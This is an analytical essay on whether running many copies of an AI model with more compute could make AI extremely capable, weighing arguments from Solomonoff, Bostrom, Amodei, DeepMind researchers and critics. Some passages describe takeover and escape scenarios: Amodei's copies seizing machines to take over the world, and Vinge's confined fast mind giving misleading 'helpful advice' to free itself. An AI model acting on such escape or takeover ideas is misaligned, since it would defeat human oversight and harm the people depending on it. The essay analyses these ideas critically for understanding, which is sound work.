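# Does copying an AI's skills and adding compute show that AI could become extremely capable?

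## The argument, its terms and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs are software, so whoever has one can run many copies of it or give a single job more computing power. Take a program that reviews commercial contracts about as well as a competent lawyer. Its owner can run 10,000 copies at once to review 10,000 contracts, or put extra computers on one contract to finish the review sooner. Neither requires a better program. Many writers on AI infer from this that AI could become extremely capable, and in some versions of the argument, more capable than all of humanity together. Critics reply that the inference assumes what it sets out to show, because running more copies produces more contract reviews, and a further argument is needed to show that the copies could do anything else.

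### Models, copies and compute

The core of a current AI system is a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model and adjust the weights until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Training the leading models is slow and very expensive. Once training stops, whatever the model has learned is stored in that file.

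Using the model is separate from training it. Someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and feeds in a contract, and the chips do the arithmetic that turns the contract into a review. Engineers call this inference, and the computation it uses is inference compute, as opposed to training compute. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model. Many copies can run from the same weights at once without further training, each with its own document and notes. Each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs.

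A law firm cannot copy a good lawyer. What she has learned in twenty years of practice is stored in the connections of her brain, and nobody knows how to read it out and write it into another. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that contrasts software with brains, which reproduce slowly and start out helpless, with no memory of what their parents learned. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a computer can copy a program's memory state as exactly as its code, so even recent experience carries over. If a program that works on contracts has spent a month on one client's files and kept notes, its owner can duplicate it with the notes included.

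Copying the program does not change its base skill, which is what a single running copy can do with its usual tools and an ordinary compute budget. If the program tends to overlook a certain kind of indemnity clause, 10,000 copies will tend to overlook it too.

### Four meanings of "capable"

A good deal of the disagreement about copying comes from sliding between meanings of the word "capable", and four of them need separate names.

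Quantity of work is how many tasks that the base skill already covers get done in a given time. Speed is how soon a single task is finished, measured by the clock. Suppose one copy takes an hour to review a contract. Ten thousand copies can review 10,000 contracts in that hour, a job that would take a single copy about fourteen months, running day and night. This raises quantity ten-thousandfold but leaves speed unchanged, because a client waiting for one particular contract still waits an hour.

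Task range is the set of tasks the AI can do at all, however long they take. The program can review a standard supply agreement, but it may be unable to devise a way of financing a company that no lawyer has thought of and that holds up in court, no matter how much time it has. Power over events is how far an AI or a group of AIs can bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition. For example, reviewing an agreement flawlessly does not give the program the power to make the other side sign it.

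*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates most of this with baking. Someone can become a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Power over events would be different, such as driving the bakery across the street out of business, which would depend on rents and customers as well as on baking.

### The argument written out

With these terms the argument has five steps and two conclusions.

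1. An AI has some base skill.
2. Whoever holds the trained model can copy that skill for the cost of running it.
3. Compute is for sale in very large amounts.
4. More copies, or more compute, get more done or get it done sooner.

The modest conclusion follows: quantity of work and speed could become extremely large.

5. Enough quantity and speed amounts to, or produces, wide task range and power over events.

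The strong conclusion follows: task range or power over events could become extremely large.

Steps 1 and 2 describe programs that exist. Step 3 depends on money, chips and electricity, which can be quantified. Step 4 is nearly trivial for 10,000 unrelated contracts but much less so for a single contract, because some parts of a job have to wait for others. The modest conclusion is therefore safer as a claim about how much work gets done than about how fast a job gets done. Its value also depends on the base skill in step 1, since copying a program that can sort e-mail only gets more e-mail sorted.

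Most of the dispute concerns step 5. The phrase "amounts to, or produces" covers two different claims, and writers do not always make clear which they intend. The first is that a large enough volume of fast work is itself extreme capability, much as a large enough army is a strong one. Disagreement about this claim is partly about the meaning of words. The second is that quantity and speed cause extreme capability. The copies might make many attempts at a problem that defeats any one of them, divide it up, do the research that leads to a better model, or earn money and buy influence with it. Each of these could hold for some tasks and fail for others, and someone who accepts one need not accept the rest. Some writers do not need all of step 5. Holden Karnofsky, for example, argues from sheer numbers directly to power over events, without requiring that the range of tasks AI can do becomes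 wider.

The two sides can easily talk past each other, as in an early exchange in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with short replies. It quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who saw no reason to treat AI as an exception among technologies, since "we already have billions of humans". The reply is that speed, copyability and shared goals would be transformative by themselves. Deutsch's remark has some force against an appeal to numbers alone, because a few billion extra minds of the usual kind would be more of what the world already has. It has less force against speed, which no number of ordinary humans can supply. But the reply doesn't define "transformative", and enormous quantities of cheap routine work would transform the world even if the range of tasks AI could do stayed the same.

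### Solomonoff's ten thousand duplicates

The argument is decades older than the language models it is now applied to. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of future AI milestones, including a machine with problem-solving ability near that of a human in the fields it was built for and, next, a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community. He estimated that at most several thousand people actually moved computer science forward. He therefore proposed to reach the second milestone without any new idea, by building ten thousand duplicates of the human-level machine, which he thought should take not much more than ten years. In nearly the same words as step 2 of the argument, he noted that training the first machine would be very expensive but training the next would be very cheap, because the contents of memory transfer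 quickly from one machine to another.

He then added a feedback. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

By the first equation, money adds artificial researchers at the going price of compute. By the second, the price falls faster the more researchers there are. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, as he took the trend of his day to be. Together the equations give

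dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth that depends on the square of c runs away. For any positive R, c reaches infinity after a finite time.

To illustrate, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on would add a tenth of a community annually at the starting price (R = 0.1), and the infinity would arrive about eleven years later. He did not believe in the infinity, writing that in science such a result usually means the equations are breaking down, and he singled out the assumption of ever-cheaper computation as the critical part. His more modest estimate was growth by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years.

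These equations describe growth in the number of researchers and have no term for a machine that can do something a human computer scientist cannot. Solomonoff draws a stronger conclusion in the surrounding text, where he imagines a scientific community 100 times as large producing relativity, quantum mechanics, lasers, digital computers and the rest of a century's advances within one year. This assumes that discoveries increase in proportion to the number of researchers, which is a form of step 5. In an afterthought he goes further, arguing without measurements that multiplying a single machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n, because the parts of one machine can exchange everything they hold while two scientists can only talk.

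### Whether speed counts as intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers separated two things that discussions of runaway AI had tended to run together. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, an intelligence explosion is the process that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965: a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a still better one, which designs a better one again. A speed explosion needs no better designers, only faster ones. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs running on those processors do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, within which speed passes every bound. (Physical limits would stop it somewhere, as Chalmers says.)

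He credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff and mentions in a footnote that the same article discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The population explosion arguably fits the equations better than the speed explosion does, since c counts researchers.

Chalmers holds that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. He also assumes, for the purposes of his argument, that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. That assumption rules out the "amounts to" reading of step 5, at least for speed and task range. By superintelligence he means a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and making a lawyer faster would not in itself produce that. Speed could lead to superintelligence only by producing some other change.

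Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon renewed attention to copying in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which lists duplicability among the advantages of machine minds. They argued that the first AI may require long research, but each further one requires only hardware and a copy of the software, so the number of digital minds can grow to fill whatever hardware there is.

Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" more broadly than Chalmers. He distinguished three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance must far exceed that of any current cognitive system "across many very general domains", according to the EA Forum glossary entry *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual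 tasks that humans in practice cannot. A human-level program running a million times faster than a person would therefore be a superintelligence for Bostrom but not for Chalmers, although the two could still agree about everything the program can do. This is a good reason to argue about quantity, speed, range and power rather than the label.

Bostrom said the forms differ in "direct reach" because each suits different tasks. A collective, for instance, does best on work that splits into parallel parts. But he argued that their "indirect reach" is the same, because each form could in time bring about the others. This is a short version of the "produces" reading of step 5. A large or fast population of AIs that lacks some ability can still acquire it by building a system that has it, provided that building such a system is within the population's own task range. People who stress this condition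 usually cite Vernor Vinge's image of a dog's mind running at enormous speed.

The three forms draw on Bostrom's list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, which AI Impacts reprints. The list includes duplicability and two neighbouring entries that would make copies more useful than the same number of unrelated individuals. Copies that share a goal would avoid the frictions of human organisations, and a billion of them could synchronise their records so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom offered these as expectations about future machines, and he noted that sharing memories requires a common format, which the first emulations of human brains would lack.

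The best-known number on the list compares the speeds of components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. But a machine may need an enormous number of cycles to do what a brain does in a few firings, so a digital lawyer would not necessarily read ten million times faster than a human one.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

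The version of the argument with the widest audience today uses much smaller speed ratios. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay of his. Such a model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the hardware used to train it can later run millions of instances of it. This reuse of hardware explains how step 3 could happen, since a company with enough chips to train the model already has the chips to run many copies. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the copies to use their full speed.

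His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten cognitive actions in the time anyone else takes one, and to consider how a national security adviser should view their arrival. He writes that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The best counterargument he sees is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars and speed up the building of robots, and that people already often act on behalf of others they have never met.

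Amodei's premises are stronger than the bare argument needs. He starts with a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems. The model therefore has a wide task range from step 1, before anyone copies it, and the copies add power over events. The objection that a million copies of a mediocre program remain mediocre does not apply to his argument. Nor can anyone cite his country of geniuses as evidence that copying turns ordinary skill into genius, because he never claims that it does. He expects the genius to come from continued progress in training, based on a decade of steadily improving models. To get from a population of geniuses to control of the world, he relies on an analogy with human countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, where the same worry has been real.

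### Google DeepMind's table of advantages

Genewein and colleagues start from a lower level. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and their report is about how one might get from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define an ASI as a system that, on virtually all kinds of task, reliably outperforms a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. A collective of millions of instances can count as one ASI. Copies and speed may help a system meet this standard, but the standard is defined by results, so it does not settle step 5 in advance.

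A table in the report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with faster or more plentiful compute. They fall roughly under the four senses of capability as follows.

| Advantage | What it consists in | What it raises directly |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Material goes in and out at high bandwidth; current language models can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
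| Internal processing speed | More compute lengthens the chain of reasoning that fits into a given time, or runs more chains side by side | Speed and quantity |
| Working memory and memorization | The system holds far more at once than a person can, and memorizes large parts of the internet | Speed, and perhaps task range |
| Substrate independence | The program can move to another computer, possibly while it runs | Quantity |
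| Lossless replication | Users can copy code and memory state exactly, and start, halt or restore copies at will | Quantity |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can store and replay one another's experience; similar copies can even pool raw learning signals | Base skill, and so perhaps task range |

Most of the table supports the modest conclusion. Two entries bear directly on task range, and neither relies on the number of copies or their speed as such. The first is that a task may require more material in view at once than a person can manage. The second is that pooled experience may train a better model, though Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what somebody else did is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions oneself.

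They also separate the two conclusions more clearly than most. They multiply better hardware (1.5 times a year), growing investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) to estimate that "effective compute" grows about elevenfold a year. They round this down to ten and stress that every factor is uncertain. Even without the growth in investment, they estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. Cognitive work of the kinds AI can already do would then become cheap and abundant. This modest conclusion, which they call Cognitive Industrialization, does not rely on step 5, and they expect some degree of it even if frontier models stop improving.

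Genewein and colleagues are less sure about the rest. They expect more effective compute to help produce abilities that no present model or group of agents has, through larger training runs, longer reasoning, bigger collectives and AI research done by AIs. The size of the gain depends on how capabilities scale with effective compute. If new capabilities grow in proportion to it, exponential growth in compute would make them grow exponentially too. Progress would be only linear if each further step takes exponentially more compute than the last. They consider it impossible to say definitively which will happen, but they think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Their view therefore depends largely on what many copies can do together. Even then, they regard ASI as subject to physical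 and mathematical limits, neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

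## Checking whether the argument assumes its conclusion

An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that a person would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. Suppose a law firm doubts that a witness is honest, so a junior lawyer asks him, and he says he is. His answer gives the firm no reason to trust him, because the firm would believe it only if it already trusted him. The argument is still logically valid, since if everything the witness says is true, then he is honest.

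Calling an argument circular is therefore an objection to the reasons for a premise, and the argument's wording may not settle whether the objection is right. For example, every contract in the blue cabinet is a supply agreement, and this contract comes from the blue cabinet, so it is a supply agreement. If the clerk has explained her filing rule, the argument tells us something about a folder nobody has opened. The same argument, word for word, is circular if the only ground for its first claim is that somebody opened every folder, including this one.

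People also use "circular" for arguments that have a different fault or none. "If a program reviews contracts as well as a lawyer does, 10,000 copies can do the work of 10,000 lawyers" is a conditional claim, so it can be true even if no such program exists. It misleads only if someone later treats the condition as already met. An argument can also be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and still need evidence for a premise that nobody has supported. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, makes this kind of complaint about superintelligence. It says nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so people rely on assumptions and inferences, much as they do when predicting whether China will invade Taiwan.

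Nobody seems to have published a charge of circularity against the exact argument from copying, so the four versions below are reconstructed from objections to related arguments. The closest published objection is in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Some defenders of the idea say that human level is a natural tipping point because only humans are clever enough to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes that humans are clever enough to build the machine that starts this growth. He is only partly right by the cabinet test, because someone might have reasons for that premise that do not depend on believing in a singularity, such as a long record of progress in AI.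 The premise would then be open to doubt, but the argument would not be circular.

### A dog that thinks faster

The simplest objection is that copying multiplies a skill without raising it, so the argument can reach an extreme result only by assuming an extreme skill at the start. The usual example is a dog whose mind is sped up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. Walsh uses the same example, with a sped-up dog that still can't play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which faster thinking may not be able to replace.

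The dog is a good counterexample. It is hard to believe that speed would bring new abilities to every kind of mind, so step 5 looks false as a general rule. But a counterexample does not show that the argument is circular, and step 5 could still hold for some minds. Vinge thought it held for minds like ours, at least as regards power over events. His dog appears in a passage about keeping a machine locked up, where he asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of your own time, he writes, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. His timing is a little optimistic, because at that ratio a guard who takes one minute to answer a question keeps the prisoner waiting for nearly two years, so the escape would depend on how fast the guard responds. Vinge called such a sped-up human mind weakly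 superhuman. He kept the term "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017), another computer scientist, replies that Walsh's dog example rests only on intuition until someone runs the experiment on an accurate digital dog. He writes that trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of lessons. He adds that Intel's 286 processor, a 1980s chip, is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up.

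Yampolskiy's guess about dogs is no better founded than Vinge's. The chip example is more useful. Given enough memory, a slow processor could eventually transcribe a recording, but it could not keep up with a live speaker. A faster chip could make live recognition possible, but somebody would still have to write the speech-recognition program first. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions two more replies to the dog example: an AI might have more powerful mental representations than people do, and engineers might one day emulate a human brain. Both replies work by replacing the dog with a better mind, which Vinge had already allowed for when he wrote that a dog "cleverly rewired" and then sped up might be a different matter.

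Walsh's point about experience is weaker than his point about speed. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi in less than 24 hours of practice at each. The example comes from an essay by Lukas Gloor, which Magnus Vinding quotes and criticises in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Vinding objects that people had spent decades developing the hardware and many years developing the algorithm before those 24 hours began. This is fair, but the program still gained a great deal of experience in a day. Games are an easy case, however, because the program can play against itself without waiting for anyone, whereas a digital lawyer cannot find out overnight how a new clause fares in court.

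A dog also can't write anything down. A mind that can take notes, make tools and learn from its mistakes may start each year where it ended the last, so its progress could accumulate over a long time. The base skill therefore doesn't have to be extreme, but it does have to let the AI build on its own results if copying and speed are to widen the range of tasks it can do.

Human organisations are independent evidence for step 5. Genewein and colleagues point out that a modern research institution can tackle interdisciplinary problems that no single polymath could, and anyone can check this without holding any view about AI. The support is limited, because the members of an institution know different things. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human groups to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of one model can easily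 work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" whether they can be diverse enough. Experiments on groups of AI copies have started to address this question.

### Deutsch on universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch has a more radical account of why a fast human would get further than a fast dog. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. On this view, the only hardware limits on a person are speed and memory, and technology can add to both. Yampolskiy uses a closely related idea, the Church–Turing thesis, to explain why some experts treat human-level intelligence as special.

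Deutsch believes that explanations work the same way. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can provide more of it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, he regards the claim as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and so a person. He doesn't put animals in this category. He tells Patel that a wolf dodging trees it has never seen before is running a very sophisticated inherited program, without creating anything.

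If Deutsch is right, the dog example is no objection to speeding up a human-level AI, because such an AI could in time understand anything that can be understood. But a human could too, so copying could never enable an AI to do tasks that humans couldn't do in principle. Its only advantages would be in quantity, speed and perhaps power over events. This explains why he was unimpressed by the idea of adding more minds to the existing billions.

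Much depends on the words "in principle", and Deutsch concedes that some problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ round trips. A computer that checks a billion of them a second would need around ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all. A billion such computers would still need about 140,000 years, and adding six more cities would cancel the gain. In practice, good algorithms solve a 30-city problem almost at once because they rule out nearly all the routes without checking them, so a better method helps far more here than a billion copies of a bad one.

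Patel says that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot total a bank deposit slip. He asks Deutsch whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, given the right culture and motivation, because apart from brain damage, people differ only in mental software that they can change. When Patel mentions "cognitively demanding" jobs, Deutsch accuses him of begging the question, since the phrase already treats a person's choice as a limit of their brain. Patel responds that literacy scores correlate with the kind of work people do, and that identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQs. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere. He may or may not be right about that, but Patel's evidence properly answers the charge of circularity because it does not rely on the disputed phrase.

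One reader in the forum thread also objects that limits on quantity amount to limits on quality, because a finite memory limits the concepts a mind can hold. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would not have known why he was doing it and could not have worked the rules out again if he forgot them. A third difficulty is that a universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but being universal does not provide it with a program for, say, inventing a new way to finance a company.

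Deutsch's view also shows that the term "task range" needs a time limit to be useful. If it means whatever a mind can do however long it takes, then all universal minds have the same range. If the limit is a century, say, then speed widens the range. A program that runs a thousand times faster fits 100,000 years of thinking into the century, so it can finish some tasks that the slower program can't. This gives step 5 some support without assuming it, though the travelling salesman example shows that a thousandfold speedup can make little difference when a problem is hard enough.

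### One word for several things

The next version of the charge is that "capable" refers to quantity in the premises but to task range or power in the conclusion. This would be equivocation, which makes an argument invalid rather than circular, though trying to fix it can make the argument circular.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this fault in another argument about AI. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence like ours but greater, which includes the ability to question whether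 a goal is worth having. The second requires instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. The argument is invalid if it uses both meanings, and they argue that one of the premises is false if it uses only one.

Their target is not copying, and critics dispute what they say about goals, but their method carries over.

| "Capable" in the premises | "Capable" in the conclusion | Result |
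|---|---|---|
| Quantity or speed | Quantity or speed | Valid; this is the modest conclusion |
| Quantity or speed | Task range or power over events | Invalid unless someone adds step 5 |
| Task range or power over events | Task range or power over events | Valid, but the premise now says what the argument was meant to show |

In the last row, equivocation turns into circularity. Someone who insists that 10,000 copies are "more capable" than one, meaning that they can do tasks one copy cannot, has already assumed the strong conclusion.

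A defender of the argument could define capability broadly enough to include quantity, so that more quantity always means more capability. Müller and Cannon consider a similar move, in which general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, and answer that the premise about goals would then hold only for the instrumental part. Likewise, doubling the number of contract reviews increases one component of this broad capability and may leave the others unchanged. A million copies of AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would play a million games of Go and nothing else. Müller and Cannon also contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that losing one battle will win the war. Adding more soldiers with only the foot soldier's skill would not get the general's job done.

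Vinding instead distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals in general. He writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and no more energy would be available than the day before. People might improve their machines sooner, but he sees limits to that too. Most machines that use or harvest energy already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, which leaves room for between one and three doublings. He also observes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable and even declined a little.

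Vinding accuses writers on AI of something like a "motte and bailey", which means retreating to an easily defended claim when challenged and returning to a more ambitious one afterwards. The easy claim is that AI will have greater cognitive abilities, and the ambitious one is that it will be better at achieving anything. Vinding is right that these differ. Cleverer lawyers, for example, do not make ships sail faster. His efficiency figures are less convincing, because people can achieve more even where efficiency has reached its limit. A vaccine or a new form of contract can change a great deal without improving any engine. This disagreement is about facts, so data on the economy and technology can help to resolve it.

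People who say that a large group of AIs would count as a superintelligence are not necessarily equivocating, as long as they say what they mean by the word. The forum post *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, titled in reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it an "annoying semantic argument" to deny the label to a collective. It argues that if a big computer answered all our questions and built nanomachines, nobody would care that it had many parts inside. This is a fair answer to an objection about the label, but the example assumes that the computer can already do this range of tasks. The post also accepts that many parallel copies might not help with some tasks, such as a system's examination of its own goals.

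### Human-level skill at everything

Many versions of the argument start with an AI that can do whatever a human can. A critic may say that this premise alone supports the conclusion and that copying adds nothing. What a human can do includes having new ideas, running a company, learning an unfamiliar field and noticing one's own mistakes, so anyone who accepts the premise has already accepted that the AI can do a very wide range of tasks before it is copied.

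The reply is that an argument is not circular if it openly states its assumption as a condition. Karnofsky explicitly assumes human-level skill, and Amodei starts from a stronger assumption. The conditional is also not trivial, because someone could accept that one program has the assumed skill and still doubt that a large population of them would be extremely capable. A million human-level programs might interfere with one another's work, or cost too much to run. The argument goes wrong only when its conclusion is later stated without the "if", as in "AI will soon be as powerful as a country, because a million copies can run at once".

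The "if" part of the argument also has to be precise. Walsh asks whether human level means average intelligence or that of the smartest human ever. Ten thousand copies of an average person would be a very different population from ten thousand copies of a leading mathematician. Vinding points out that a phrase like "most human professions" refers to different jobs at different times. Two centuries ago nearly everyone farmed, and when machines took over that work, people moved into jobs that machines could not do. A program that could do most jobs of one period might be able to do rather few of the jobs people have once it is in use.

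The difference between "most" and "everything" matters more for copies than for people, because copies all lack the same skills. Suppose the contract program can do nineteen of the twenty steps in devising a new way to finance a company. A million copies would all get stuck on the twentieth, while a firm of human lawyers would probably include someone who could do it. Anyone who argues from human-level skill therefore has to show either that no such step is missing or that people, or differently trained models, can fill in for it. Vinding doubts that any system will suddenly acquire all human cognitive abilities at once, because the human mind has many separate parts. He expects machines to go on overtaking people one task at a time. If so, AI would not reach human-level skill on a single date, and the argument would apply to some kinds of work years before others.

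### Whether more compute means more ability

Finally, the argument is circular, or nearly so, if the only reason to believe that more compute gives more ability is that ability consists of computation. Yampolskiy comes close to this when he writes that extra memory or a faster processor improves the performance of almost any system, and that performance here is the same as intelligence. His example is that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. It would, but someone who finishes more easy items can't necessarily solve a hard one.

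Genewein and colleagues discuss a better argument, which draws on AI researcher Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". If search is central to intelligence, then more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. This argument isn't circular, because the premise about search can be tested. But it fails as it stands, because a brute-force search makes little progress on almost any realistic problem, including chess, even with more compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for example with rules of thumb or learned estimates of how good a position is. Once a program has those, more compute helps a good deal.

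The evidence that compute helps is also about particular uses of it. Researchers have found that training larger models on more data improves performance fairly predictably. These results are a reason to expect a better model from a larger training run, but they aren't direct evidence of what more copies of the old model could do, because copying is a different use of compute, even though the same chips may serve for both.

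Even if every addition of compute brings some improvement, the total improvement need not be extreme. Walsh gives the example of a system that repeatedly improves itself, each time by half as much as before. It never exceeds double its original intelligence, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, in which the additions also shrink but the sum grows without limit. That sum, however, needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. The claim that more compute gives more ability is true of both series, so a conclusion about extreme ability requires measuring how fast the gains shrink. It also requires specifying the scale used to measure intelligence because, as Walsh notes, growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on its logarithm.

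This bears on a remark by Genewein and colleagues that many readers will find persuasive. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware would allow, and write that "it seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence. They suggest that the central question may be whether compute can keep growing for long enough.

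The sentence gives no reason. It is only a claim that the opposite view is hard to defend, which is how the opposite view seems to anyone with a strong intuition. A more exact test is to apply the paper's own standard for superintelligence, a ten-year project by tens of thousands of experts. If there are 30,000 experts, they put in 300,000 years of work. A million AIs running at 100 times human speed do 100 million years of work in one year, more than 300 times as much, so they easily meet the standard in amount of work.

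But a human-level AI in this argument is only about as good as the median person, so the comparison is between one year of an expert's work and some 300 years of an average person's. The 300 years are plainly better for checking a huge archive of contracts, but they might be worth very little for a problem in pure mathematics unless the average person spends much of that time becoming an expert. A person might well do so, given centuries. Whether the AIs would depends on how well they learn from experience, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the ingredients that current systems lack and that researchers are trying to add. The intuition has some support, because long study and large organisations do make people more capable. That makes the conclusion plausible for a population that learns and specialises as people do, but leaves open whether it holds for a billion identical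 programs that do not.

### Claims that need evidence of their own

The four charges show where a writer could assume the conclusion without noticing, though none of them shows that the argument must be circular. A reader can guard against that mistake by asking for separate evidence for each of the following claims.

1. One copy has the skill in question. "Human-level" should come with a list of tasks and a statement of which humans, and the evidence should come from single copies doing the real job.
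2. Enough compute is available to run the stated number of copies at the stated speed, at a price somebody would pay.
3. The task divides into parts that copies can do at the same time, or its steps can run faster. A large number of copies is no evidence for either.
4. Extra attempts or longer thinking bring harder tasks within reach, and somebody can tell when an attempt has succeeded.
5. Copies that share the same training gain something from working together, even though they tend to make the same mistakes. Results from human teams are only indirect evidence.
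6. The copies can build a better successor, and the improvements do not shrink too fast. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption.
7. More cognitive work changes what happens in the world. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, questions the common premise that human software engineers are by far the main bottleneck in building better machines. If energy or factories hold things up instead, a million extra programmers will make less difference than their number suggests.
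8. The gains add up to something extreme on a scale chosen in advance. A claim that they are positive, or even that they never stop, is weaker than this.

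## Counting the copies that a given amount of compute can run

Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how many copies of a model can run on the chips used to train it. Both use counts of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word.

### From training compute to years of work

Let N be the number of weights that the model uses for each token. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so engineers count the "active" ones. To produce one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, or 2N operations. Training on one token takes the same 2N operations, plus about twice as many to work out how to adjust the weights, which makes 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the chips then spend the same number of operations on running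 the model, they produce

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run. The number of tokens that the training compute could generate therefore depends only on how many tokens the developers trained the model on.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens. The same compute can then generate 90 trillion. To convert tokens into workers, suppose also that the model writes ten tokens for each second a lawyer would have spent on the job. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year works 7.2 million seconds, so replacing a year of that work takes 72 million tokens. Ninety trillion tokens would therefore replace 1.25 million years of a lawyer's work. But a model that reasons at length before it answers may write far more than ten tokens for each second of the lawyer's time.

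| Tokens per second of human work | Tokens per worker-year | Worker-years from 90 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 million | 1.25 million |
| 100 | 720 million | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 billion | 12,500 |

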